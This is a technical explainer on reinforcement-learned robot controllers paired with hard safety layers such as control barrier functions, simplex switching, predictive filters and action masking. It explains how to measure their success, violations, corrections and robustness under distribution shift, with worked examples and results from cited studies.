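# Measuring the robustness of learned controllers with hard safety layers under distribution shift

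## Learned controllers, hard safety layers and distribution shift

A learned controller operates a machine using a rule learned in training, whereas a conventional controller uses a rule that an engineer wrote. Learned controllers already make humanoid robots climb stairs and fly small drones, and researchers are trying them on spacecraft docking and insulin dosing. They can handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write a good rule, but there is no guarantee of how they will behave in situations that did not occur in training.

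Engineers often put a safety layer between a learned controller and the machine it controls. The layer checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. The literature also calls it a safety filter, a shield, or run time assurance (RTA). Conditions in use often differ from those in training, which researchers call distribution shift, so engineers have to measure how well the controller and layer cope with it together. This is difficult because the two can fail separately, and a good layer can mask the failures of a bad controller.

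Safety layers predate the neural network controllers they are now used with. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one used on F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A layer of this kind works the same way whatever produces the commands, so the design is attractive for neural networks, which engineers can rarely verify directly.

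### A robot that learns to reach a goal

One small navigation task, which Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use for their tests, supplies most of the vocabulary. A round robot starts at a random point in a square room. The goal is at another random point, with obstacles in between. The *state* $x$ is whatever description of the situation suffices to predict what comes next, here mainly the robot's position. The *action* $u$ is the velocity that the robot takes on for one short time step $\Delta t$, so that

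$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k\,\Delta t .$$

The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run, which ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or runs out of time. The *reward* is a number the simulator gives after every step. In this task the robot gets 1 for reaching the goal and further reward for progress towards it, and loses 1 for a collision and 10 for running out of time.

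*Reinforcement learning* adjusts the weights so that the policy collects as much reward as possible over whole episodes. The quantity it tries to raise is the expected *return*,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. Algorithms differ in where their data come from. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from actions that the current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from actions that came from elsewhere. The distinction matters once a safety layer starts to swap actions during training.

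Nothing in this procedure forbids a collision, and the robot learns to avoid obstacles largely by hitting them. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) explain in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* that this is one reason why most training takes place in simulation before the controller moves to the physical machine. The controller often performs poorly and behaves oddly after the move, because no simulator matches its machine exactly.

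### Collision-free and already lost

Defining safety as the robot touching nothing is too weak, because a robot that has touched nothing may already be unable to avoid a collision. Control engineers call the states that meet this definition the *constraint set*. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could keep from crashing.

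For a vehicle heading straight at a wall, the line between savable and lost states is a piece of school physics. Let $g$ be the gap to the wall, $v$ the approach speed and $c$ the strongest deceleration that the brakes can produce. The vehicle needs a distance of $v^2/(2c)$ to stop, so the state is recoverable only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2c} \le g .$$

With $c = 1$, a vehicle two units from the wall can travel at a speed of at most 2 and still avoid a crash. At the same speed and a gap of 1.5, a crash is unavoidable, even though the vehicle still passes every collision check at that moment.

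The *safe set* is the part of the constraint set where, from every state, some available action keeps the system inside the safe set. A system that starts there can therefore stay there forever. From the remaining states in the constraint set, which violate no constraint yet, a violation can no longer be prevented. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats these states as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The size of the safe set depends on the strength of the actuators and the speed of the machine, as well as on where the walls are. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) numerically computed the largest safe set for a small vehicle on a race track, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. For each state, this method finds how close the vehicle would come to failure under the best possible control. The safe region shrinks inwards from the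 track's edges as the speed rises.

That computation works on a grid over all state variables, so it becomes impractical when there are many. Practical layers therefore often use a safe set smaller than the true one and intervene earlier than necessary. A high intervention rate can then result from a conservative layer as much as from an unsafe policy.

### Four ways to build the layer

Every safety layer takes the state and the *proposed action* $u^{\text{prop}}$ from the policy and returns the *executed action* $u^{\text{exec}}$. The difference between the two actions is the *correction*. The policy and layer together form one closed-loop system, the *filtered controller*. Wang and colleagues divide the layer into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy known to keep the system in the safe set, and a scheme for intervening when the action fails the check. The designs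 below differ mostly in their intervention schemes.

**Switching to a backup controller.** The simplex architecture is the plainest. It predicts where the proposed action would take the system and hands control to a fixed backup controller, such as full braking, if the predicted state $\hat{x}^{+}$ lies outside the safe set $S$. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for a prediction one time step ahead:

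$$u^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} u^{\text{prop}} & \text{if } \hat{x}^{+} \in S,\\ u^{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Testing whether a state lies in $S$ is easy when engineers have a formula for $S$, as in the braking example, but often they don't. The layer can then simulate the backup controller from the predicted state onwards and accept the action if the simulated path breaks no constraint and ends somewhere known to be safe. A ground vehicle can end at a standstill, while a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, can end by circling in clear airspace. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

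**The smallest sufficient correction.** Full braking is a crude answer to an action that was only slightly too fast. A control barrier function (CBF) allows a gentler one. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside, and for which some available action always keeps the rate of decrease within a limit:

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x), \qquad \alpha > 0 .$$

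Far from the boundary $h$ is large and the system may approach quickly. On the boundary $h$ is zero, so $h$ may not fall at all and the system cannot cross. The layer looks for the action closest to the proposed one that meets this condition. With $\dot x = f(x,u)$ for the dynamics,

$$u^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \|u - u^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top} f(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

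When the condition is linear in $u$, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve fast enough for real-time control. For the robot in the room the action is the velocity itself, so $f(x,u) = u$. Writing $a = \nabla h(x)$ and $b = -\alpha\,h(x)$ leaves the single linear constraint $a^{\top}u \ge b$, and the solution needs no solver:

$$u^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} u^{\text{prop}} & \text{if } a^{\top}u^{\text{prop}} \ge b,\\[4pt] u^{\text{prop}} + \dfrac{b - a^{\top}u^{\text{prop}}}{\|a\|^2}\,a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

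Suppose the nearest obstacle is half a metre ahead of the robot's edge, so that $h = 0.5$ and $a$ is the unit vector pointing straight back. Let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. The policy proposes 1 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the side. The constraint allows an approach speed of at most 0.5 m/s, so the layer reduces the forward speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 0.4 m/s, and the robot slides around the obstacle.

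Without the sideways part, the robot creeps towards the obstacle without ever touching it or getting past, because the permitted speed falls in proportion to the gap. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, list such deadlock among the open problems of CBF layers. Deadlock is also why a collision count alone is weak evidence of whether a filtered controller works.

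**Searching for a safe plan.** A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the full safe set. At every time step it searches for a sequence of $H$ actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action and ends somewhere safe. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give a general version. If the filter weighs only the immediate correction, it reads

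$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}}\ & \|u_0 - u^{\text{prop}}\|^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & x \in X_0,\quad X_{i+1} \supseteq \{\bar f(z,u_i) + w : z\in X_i,\ w\in W\},\\ & X_i \subseteq X_c,\quad u_i \in U_c,\quad X_H \subset X_{\text{term}} .\end{aligned}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the layer's model of the machine, and $W$ contains every prediction error that the designers allow for. Each $X_i$ is the set of all states the machine might be in after $i$ steps, given those errors. All of these sets must stay within the constraints $X_c$, every action must respect the actuator limits $U_c$, and the last set must fit inside a terminal region $X_{\text{term}}$ where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. The machine executes only $u_0$, and the search starts again at the next step. Because of the terminal region, the rest of the old plan, followed by the terminal controller, remains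 available as a fallback. Some layers in reinforcement learning have no terminal region and, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note, check only the next time step. Such a check would approve the speeding car's actions until just before it reached the wall.

Several designs, including Backup CBF, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper, fall between the predictive filter and the simplex switch. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares these three by the set of states in which each does not override the policy.

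**Masking actions.** Some policies choose from a short list of actions, such as left, right, forwards and wait. A safety layer can remove the dangerous actions before the policy chooses. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the risk of each action in each state, which is the probability of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The mask allows the actions whose risk does not exceed a threshold $\delta$, or the least risky action if none qualifies. A variant lets the policy choose freely and replaces the choice if its risk is too high.

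With $\delta = 0$ the mask is an absolute ban, as long as some action passes it. Pranger and Könighofer's sample code sets $\delta$ to 0.05 and uses a horizon of 15 steps. Each risk value is calculated on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on, so an agent that takes the maximum allowed risk at every step can accumulate far more than a 5% chance of harm.

Engineers disagree about which continuous design runs most smoothly. Wang and colleagues argue that a simplex switch can chatter, switching back and forth between the policy and the backup when the policy keeps pushing at the boundary, while a CBF layer corrects smoothly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chattering and the computation needed for online optimization as weaknesses of CBF layers, and argues for simplex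 on small computers. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that predictive filters chatter too, and attribute this to policies designed without accounting for the filter. If they are right, testing the policy or the filter alone would miss the problem, because it arises from combining them.

### What the guarantee assumes

As Wang and colleagues state the theorem behind these designs, a filtered system stays safe if it starts inside the safe set that the fallback policy can maintain, and if the layer rejects every action that fails the monitor's check while the fallback passes it. The proof assumes several things about the machine, and an experimenter can deliberately violate each assumption.

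The model must be accurate, or its error must stay within a known bound. In the braking example, the layer assumes a deceleration of 1 and approves a speed of 2 at a gap of 2. If worn brakes deliver only 0.8, the vehicle needs 2.5 units to stop, half a unit more than the gap, and hits the wall even though the layer's check was correct under its model. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. Robust layers include an allowance for error, such as $W$, which makes the safe set smaller. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues obtained their allowance by experiment, comparing the states that the model predicted with the states that occurred. A bound found this way covers the conditions under which it was measured, and a distribution shift can move the system outside those conditions.

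Every formula above also assumes that the state $x$ is known. A real robot estimates its position and the positions of obstacles from cameras and other sensors, and if an estimated distance is wrong, the layer computes a correction that is valid only for the wrong state. Yang and colleagues name noisy state estimation as an obstacle to running an explicit layer on their humanoid robot.

The safety layer also needs at least one available action that satisfies the barrier condition. The robot in the room always has one, because standing still satisfies the condition wherever $h$ is not negative. A machine with momentum cannot stop instantly, and the closed-form solution, which ignores actuator limits, can require more deceleration than the brakes can deliver. A valid CBF rules this out by definition, because its condition must be achievable with the available actions, but Wang and colleagues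 stress that there is no universal method for finding a valid CBF.

The starting state matters for the same reason, since no safety layer can rescue a system from a state where failure is already unavoidable. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw starting states at random and discard those from which the filter finds no safe plan. This is sensible, but the resulting success rate does not cover the discarded states.

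Finally, computers act at intervals while much of the theory assumes continuous control. For a robot whose action is its velocity, Yang and colleagues prove that a continuous-time barrier still yields

$$h(x_k) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha\,\Delta t)^k\, h(x_0) \;-\; \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\,\Delta t},$$

where $\mu$ collects the error from treating $h$ as straight within one step. The second term vanishes as the time step shrinks. At any finite step the bound tolerates a slight dip below zero, which designers can absorb with a margin around each obstacle.

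### Penalties and cost budgets

The main alternative to blocking unsafe actions is to make them expensive during training. In the simplest version the designers subtract a fixed penalty $\beta$ from the reward whenever the robot violates a constraint:

$$r'_k = r_k - \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{violation at step } k].$$

The size of $\beta$ determines how much safety counts relative to everything else in the reward, and it is easy to choose an odd balance. In the navigation task, the penalty is 1 for a collision and 10 for running out of time. On those two terms alone, before discounting, a policy is penalized less for hitting an obstacle than for running out of time. Yang and colleagues add a separate, heavily weighted safety term in some of their training variants. If $\beta$ is too large, however, the policy barely moves.

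A *constrained Markov decision process* replaces the exchange rate with a budget. It keeps the reward and adds a cost $c_k$, for instance 1 for every step in contact with an obstacle. The task is then to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_k\Big] \le d .$$

A common way to solve it uses a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$, in effect a penalty that adjusts itself. Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves on the combined objective $J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$, and then the multiplier moves according to how far the policy overspent or underspent its budget:

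$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Too many violations drive $\lambda$ up and make the next policy more careful. If the policy stays under budget, $\lambda$ sinks and safety gets cheaper again.

The budget $d$ limits the average cost over episodes. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, there is no discounting, and $d = 0.1$. A policy that crashes in one of every ten episodes then meets the constraint exactly. Kushwaha and Biron call the expected-cost constraint weaker than pointwise safety, which requires the constraint to hold at every time step. They also distinguish it from a chance constraint, which limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. A policy can meet one of these two constraints and violate the other when a few episodes contain most of the contact.

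In the literature, a *hard* safety layer enforces its condition on the executed action at each time step, whatever the policy proposed. Penalty-based training is called *soft* because it only gives the policy a preference for safety, which is encoded in its weights and can be traded off against the task. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues add that penalty methods may have to violate the constraints in order to learn them. Even a hard layer enforces its condition on a model of the machine, so whether it protects the machine itself depends on the assumptions above.

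### How the test can differ from training

Sorting distribution shifts by the part of the control loop that changes is useful because the shifts affect the policy and the safety layer differently.

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | What it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | the arrangement of the surroundings | a narrower gap, a higher staircase | the policy; also the layer if it does not register the new obstacles |
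| Dynamics | how the machine responds to an action | a heavier load, weaker brakes | the policy and the layer's model |
| Disturbance | outside forces that come and go | wind, a shove | the policy and the layer's error bound |
| Sensing | what the controller receives about the state | noise, delay, a misplaced obstacle | the state estimate that both may share |
| Task | the goal, the command or the constraint | an order to walk into an obstacle | the policy; also the layer if the constraint changes |

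Yang and colleagues' work includes examples of most of these. They randomize the start, goal and obstacles in the navigation task. In one set of runs, they add random noise to the robot's velocity, scaled to 20% of its top speed. Their humanoid robot climbs indoor stairs with risers of 0.14 m and 0.3 m, and outdoor concrete stairs of other proportions. It estimates obstacles as cylinders from camera data and receives velocity commands that would take it straight into them.

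Whether a condition counts as a shift depends on what the policy met in training. Velocity noise of 20% is a shift for a policy trained in a noiseless simulator, but not for one trained with that noise. *Domain randomization* varies the simulator's parameters from episode to episode during training, so that fewer conditions are new to the policy. This changes only the policy. A safety layer built on a fixed model keeps that model unless its designers widen its error bound or update its parameters separately. According to Hobbs and colleagues, layers that simulate a backup manoeuvre at run time are easier to adapt, because a change in the machine or its surroundings requires only new simulation parameters, while a safe set computed in advance has to be recomputed.

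Moving from simulator to hardware usually changes several of the conditions in the table at once. The floor may have more or less grip, the motors may lag, and the camera system may locate an edge incorrectly. If a robot fails when first run on hardware, some condition was out of range, but identifying which one requires tests that vary one condition at a time.

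## What is measured: success, failure, standstill and correction

Any score for a filtered controller is a function $M(\pi, F, e)$ of the policy $\pi$, the safety layer $F$ and the environment $e$ they ran in. A change in any of the three can change the score.

A policy and its safety layer need to be tested together, because the layer changes where the policy ends up. Each correction leads to a state that the policy would not have reached by itself and may never have met in training. A policy that reaches the goal in 95% of episodes on its own therefore won't necessarily reach it safely in about 95% with the layer, even if the layer comes with a safety proof. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, treats this as a distribution shift caused by the layer. It calls for *intervention robustness*, meaning that the policy stays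 competent at its task in the states where the layer's corrections take it.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy together with a learned safety filter on a simulated driving task. The pair kept every test episode safe and earned a mean return of 19.20. When the policy trained without the filter's corrections, the mean return fell to 8.96 and the share of safe episodes fell to 98.44%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the filter also got worse, because it learns partly from the actions the policy proposes.

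The environment $e$ includes the map, the starting states, the time limit and the rule for what counts as a violation. For its simulated tests, *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) kept only starting states from which the unfiltered controller broke the constraints at least five times and a standard filter could prevent this. The results therefore provide little evidence about ordinary starts. The violation rule matters just as much. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) sends a four-legged robot through obstacle courses and counts a fall as a failure. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid only has to keep out of a protected area around a person, so it can fall away from the person and still count as safe.

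### How an episode ends

Cinun and Hu sort $N$ test episodes by how they end, which gives the success, timeout and failure rates:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{N_{\text{goal}}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{TR} = \frac{N_{\text{timeout}}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{FR} = \frac{N_{\text{fail}}}{N},\qquad \mathrm{SR}+\mathrm{TR}+\mathrm{FR}=1 .$$

Timeouts include episodes in which the robot stands still, circles or takes too long a detour. Any two of the success, failure and timeout rates determine the third, but one alone does not determine how the other episodes ended. Cinun and Hu trained their controller with and without a reward term that discourages large corrections. On the mildest of their unfamiliar maps, the version trained with the term both succeeded and failed more often. It had 98.8% successes, no timeouts and 1.2% failures, compared with 95.6%, 4.2% and 0.2% for the version trained without it.

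Studies usually report path length and travel time only for successful episodes, as Cinun and Hu do. A controller that fails on every difficult route can therefore appear fast.

The three-way split works when a violation ends the episode. A robot arm can knock over a glass and still finish its job, so *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for such arms, records two facts about each episode $i$: whether it reached the goal ($S_i = 1$) and whether it violated the safety condition ($V_i = 1$). The success rate then splits into a safe and an unsafe part,

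$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N S_i(1-V_i),\qquad \mathrm{USR} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N S_iV_i,\qquad \mathrm{SR}=\mathrm{SSR}+\mathrm{USR}.$$

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several robot-arm policies on household tasks and found that 6–21% of the successful runs contained a safety violation.

Many studies also report the mean return,

$$\hat J = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k}\gamma^k r_{i,k},$$

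where $r_{i,k}$ is the reward at step $k$ of episode $i$. It compresses everything into one number, at exchange rates that the designers of the reward chose. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, somebody shoves the simulated humanoid near the protected area. With their filter, 85.45% of episodes were safe and the mean return was 80.0. Without any filter, only 21.53% were safe, but the return was 123.2. The filtered robot gave up its balance to keep clear of the person, and the reward, which pays for locomotion, counted this as bad performance.

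### How often, how long and how deep

The *violation rate* usually means the share of episodes with at least one violation, which is how the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines it. Others count time steps. With $T_i$ for the number of steps in episode $i$ and $h$ for the function that is negative outside the safe set, the two versions are

$$\mathrm{VR}_{\text{episode}} = \frac1N\sum_i V_i,\qquad \mathrm{VR}_{\text{step}} = \frac{\sum_i\sum_k \mathbf 1[h(x_{i,k})<0]}{\sum_i T_i}.$$

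Per-episode and per-step violation rates can rank two robots in opposite orders. Over ten episodes of 100 steps each, a robot that brushes a wall for one step in every episode has a rate of 100% per episode and 1% per step. A robot that leans against a wall for 50 steps in one episode and touches nothing in the others has rates of 10% and 5%. *SafeManip* (2026), another benchmark for robot arms, adds a third denominator, the number of times a safety rule came into play.

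None of these rates distinguishes a near miss from a wide berth, or a scrape from a crash. The *smallest safety margin* of an episode does:

$$m_i = \min_k\, h(x_{i,k}).$$

If $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, $m_i$ is the closest approach in metres, and a negative value gives the depth of the violation. Zhang and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it *peak harm*. It is most useful where every controller fails, because the violation rate is then 100% for all of them. In the humanoid episodes that none of the tested controllers kept safe, mean peak harm was 0.253 without a filter and 0.153 with their filter, although single episodes varied widely.

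Margins from different studies are rarely comparable, because $h$ need not be a distance. Cinun and Hu's $h$ compares each obstacle's position with an ellipse around the robot and has no unit. The experimenter should compute the margin from the true state. If the layer misplaces an obstacle and the evaluation uses the same wrong position, the episode will be logged as safe even if the robot hits the obstacle.

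### How hard the layer works

The remaining quantities describe the correction $c_k = u^{\text{exec}}_k - u^{\text{prop}}_k$ over the $K$ steps of a test. The *intervention rate* is the share of steps with a correction larger than some tolerance $\epsilon$, and the *mean correction size* also takes in how large the corrections are:

$$\mathrm{IR} = \frac1K\sum_{k}\mathbf 1\big[\|c_k\|>\epsilon\big],\qquad \bar c = \frac1K\sum_{k}\|c_k\| .$$

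*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* sets the tolerance relative to the size of the executed action. It measures total correction as $\sqrt{\sum_k\|c_k\|^2}$, which grows with run length, so only runs of equal length can be compared. It also reports the largest single correction, because large corrections tend to make the machine jerk.

To detect chattering, the experimenter looks at how fast the executed action changes from step to step:

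$$\delta u_k = \frac{u^{\text{exec}}_k-u^{\text{exec}}_{k-1}}{\Delta t},\qquad \|\Delta u\| = \sqrt{\sum_k\|\delta u_k\|^2}.$$

Suppose a policy always proposes 1 m/s and the controller runs at ten steps per second. One safety layer lets every second action through and cuts the others to 0.5 m/s. Another always cuts the speed to 0.75 m/s. The mean correction is 0.25 m/s for both. The first layer looks better by intervention rate because it intervenes half as often, but it accelerates or brakes the robot at 5 m/s² on every step, while the second keeps the speed constant.

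The same conflict appears in real designs. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* compares an ordinary predictive filter, which minimizes only the immediate correction, with versions that minimize corrections over the next 2, 5 or 10 steps. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, minimizing over more steps reduced the rate of change of the input by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52%. The filter also made more corrections, because it intervened earlier and more gently.

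A high intervention rate can also mean that the experiment is mostly testing the layer. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a pendulum test where the layer overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps, and the result was in effect a standard linear controller. More intervention doesn't always mean more safety, either. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) compares learned filters over 50 trials each. The unfiltered controller violated the constraint in 46% of trials, and one filter reduced this to 2%. Another filter was so conservative that it took over too often, and it reduced violations only to 22%. A low intervention rate is ambiguous too, because a layer also doesn't intervene when it fails to detect an obstacle.

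### An invented comparison

In a made-up example, two filtered controllers each run 100 episodes of the navigation task. The cautious one reaches the goal 60 times, gets stuck 40 times and never collides. The bold one reaches the goal 88 times, runs out of time 4 times and collides 8 times. The returns in the table are undiscounted and count only the reward at the end of each episode, which is always 1 for a success.

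| Metric | Cautious | Bold | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 88% | bold |
| Timeout rate | 40% | 4% | bold |
| Failure rate | 0% | 8% | cautious |
| Mean return, timeout −10, collision −1 | −3.40 | 0.40 | bold |
| Mean return, timeout −1, collision −10 | 0.20 | 0.04 | cautious |

The first pair of penalties comes from Yang and colleagues' version of the task, and the second pair swaps them. The winner differs between the last two rows, although the controllers are the same.

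Which controller is better depends on how bad a collision is. Suppose a success scores 1, a timeout 0 and a collision $-L$. The cautious controller then scores 60 and the bold one $88 - 8L$, so the bold one is better if $L$ is less than 3.5. That may well be true for a slow robot with soft bumpers, but it certainly isn't for a spacecraft about to dock. No metric can determine $L$, but readers can apply their own value if a study reports all three rates.

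The best training setting can depend on the measure. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a small quadrotor under five settings, then flew it along a figure-eight path. The highest return (316.1), the smoothest input and the fewest violations during training (2.7%) each came from a different setting. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since each setting had five trials and the violation rates varied widely.

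### A perfect record from doing nothing

A robot with its motors unplugged would have no collisions, like the cautious controller, but its success rate would be zero. If its policy also proposed no motion, it would have an intervention rate of zero, no corrections and a perfectly smooth input. In a room with fixed obstacles, its safety margin would never shrink either, so it would get the top score on every safety metric above.

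This loophole does raise the safety scores of real policies. Peng and colleagues tested general-purpose robot-arm policies on tasks they had not been specifically trained for. The policies had no safety layer, only a monitor that recorded violations without intervening. Between 78% and 83% of the runs looked safe, but in many of these the arm never engaged with any of the task's objects. Of all the runs in which it did, 30–54% contained a violation.

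Peng and colleagues report figures for one policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, before and after further training on safe demonstrations. Before, it engaged in 41% of runs and caused a violation in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. Afterwards, it engaged in 84% and caused a violation in 21% of those, or about 18% of all runs. The small drop in the overall violation rate understates the improvement, because the policy engaged twice as often and its risk of a violation when it engaged fell by more than half.

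The remedy is to report the share of episodes that exposed the controller to danger and to calculate the violation rate within those episodes. *SafeManip* does this with a coverage figure. It takes the safety rules that came into play when a demonstrator did the task and reports the fraction that also came into play in the policy's run. For a mobile robot, the equivalent might be the share of episodes in which it came within a metre of an obstacle. A controller that engages only in easy cases will look good on the conditional rate, so this rate belongs next to the success rate rather than in its place.

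### From scores to robustness

Robustness concerns how these scores change when the environment does. The experimenter freezes the policy and the layer, and then varies $e$. Let $s$ be the size of the shift, with $s=0$ for the training conditions, and let $M(s)$ be a score for which higher is better, such as the success rate. Four measures are common:

- The **drop**, $M(0)-M(s)$, compares training conditions with one shifted condition.
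- The **curve** plots $M(s)$ for a series of shift sizes.
- The **worst score**, $\min_{e\in\mathcal D} M(\pi,F,e)$, is the lowest result over a set $\mathcal D$ of conditions.
- The **tolerated shift** is the largest perturbation up to which the score stays at or above a target $m$:

$$s^{*} = \max\{\,s : M(s')\ge m \ \text{ for all } s'\le s\,\}.$$

The drop is the easiest measure to report but also the easiest to misread, because a controller with little success to lose cannot drop far. It also depends on the underlying metric. Suppose the two invented controllers now face narrower gaps. The cautious one succeeds 30 times, times out 70 times and still never collides. The bold one succeeds 70 times, times out 5 times and collides 25 times. Measured by failure rate, the cautious controller is perfectly robust and the bold one has become three times worse. Measured by success rate, the cautious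 one has lost half its successes and the bold one about a fifth. The two controllers now score equally if one collision cancels 1.6 successes, down from 3.5 before the gaps narrowed.

Plotting a curve of the score against the shift requires a shift with a numerical size, such as noise strength or the weight of a load. Map layouts have no natural scale. Cinun and Hu label their three unfamiliar maps Low, Medium and High Shift, but the maps differ in several ways at once, including the width of the passages and the size and shape of the obstacles, so the order is plausible but the distances between the levels have no numerical meaning. Peng and colleagues instead change one thing at a time, such as the background or an object's position. This shows what caused a drop in the score, but not how the score behaves as the change grows.

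A controller is *brittle* if its score falls steeply or suddenly as the shift increases. For tests at sizes $s_1<s_2<\dots$, the steepest section of the curve is a simple measure:

$$B=\max_j \frac{M(s_j)-M(s_{j+1})}{s_{j+1}-s_j}.$$

Among the methods Cinun and Hu tested for comparison, the navigation system SEA-Nav succeeded in 93.8% of episodes on the Low map, 50.6% on the Medium map and none on the High map. Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL succeeded in 61.2%, 46.2% and 31.0%. SEA-Nav is more brittle but by far the better choice on the Low map, so which system ranks higher depends on the map tested.

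Hard safety layers can produce sudden drops because they work with fixed margins. Take the vehicle that brakes from a speed of 2 and needs 2 units to stop according to the layer's model. Suppose the layer adds a margin of 0.25 and starts braking at a gap of 2.25. If the brakes really deliver a deceleration of $c$ instead of 1, the vehicle stops after $2/c$ units:

| True deceleration $c$ | Space left at standstill | Collision |
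|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | no |
| 0.90 | 0.03 | no |
| 0.85 | −0.10 | yes |

A test that records only collisions shows no effect until the brakes have lost about 11% of their strength, and from then on every full-speed approach ends in a crash. The remaining space shrinks from the first row on, so logging the smallest margin lets an experimenter see that failure is approaching. Widely spaced tests may show that there is a threshold but not where it is.

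### Three meanings of "robust"

The field has no agreed definition of robustness. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) call the word highly overloaded and distinguish two properties it often refers to. When conditions change, a policy may keep earning a high return, or it may keep satisfying its safety constraints. They use the second sense and define a policy as robust if it still avoids failure under action noise stronger than any in training. They measure this as the share of 100 episodes without a failure at each noise level. This is easy to test and can be plotted as a curve against noise level, but it does not require the policy to accomplish anything. Some of their simulated one-legged hoppers learned to stand still, which they call "arguably the most robust behaviour".

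A stricter definition asks for safety in the worst case over an *uncertainty set*, a collection of all the environments that the designers consider possible. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write $\mathcal P$ for this set and require

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \Pr\nolimits_{P,\pi}[\text{no violation}] \ \ge\ 1-p,$$

where $p$ is the accepted risk. They estimate from samples how likely each action is to lead to each next state, put an interval around every estimate, and let an imagined adversary choose the most harmful values inside the intervals. The result is a guarantee rather than a test score, and it holds for the real environment as long as that lies in the set.

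Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report reward and safety side by side, which shows how much reward is lost to the safety guarantee. In their experiments on small games and a media-streaming problem, small samples produced wide intervals, and the resulting caution kept the shield well above the required safety level but reduced reward. On one version of Pacman, the smallest sample sizes left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. A shield built on the estimates alone, without intervals, often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety threshold when data were scarce.

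Cinun and Hu use "robustness" in a third sense, to mean success in environments that the controller never saw in training. Only this definition rules out a motionless robot. It is also the least general of the three, because it covers only the maps tested. Their controller's 61.4% success rate on the High Shift map implies no bound for a fourth map. The cautious controller from the invented example could, without contradiction, pass Massiani and colleagues' kind of test because noise never made it collide, and do badly on Cinun and Hu's.

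## How training with a safety layer changes the policy

Reinforcement learning fits a policy to the consequences of its actions, and a safety layer changes those consequences. Suppose the robot in the room proposes full speed towards an obstacle. Without a layer, it crashes and loses reward, so after enough crashes the policy proposes a lower speed. With a layer, the robot is slowed to a gentle approach and doesn't collide, so training does little to change the proposal. Two policies that start from the same weights can therefore end up very different if only one of them trains with the layer.

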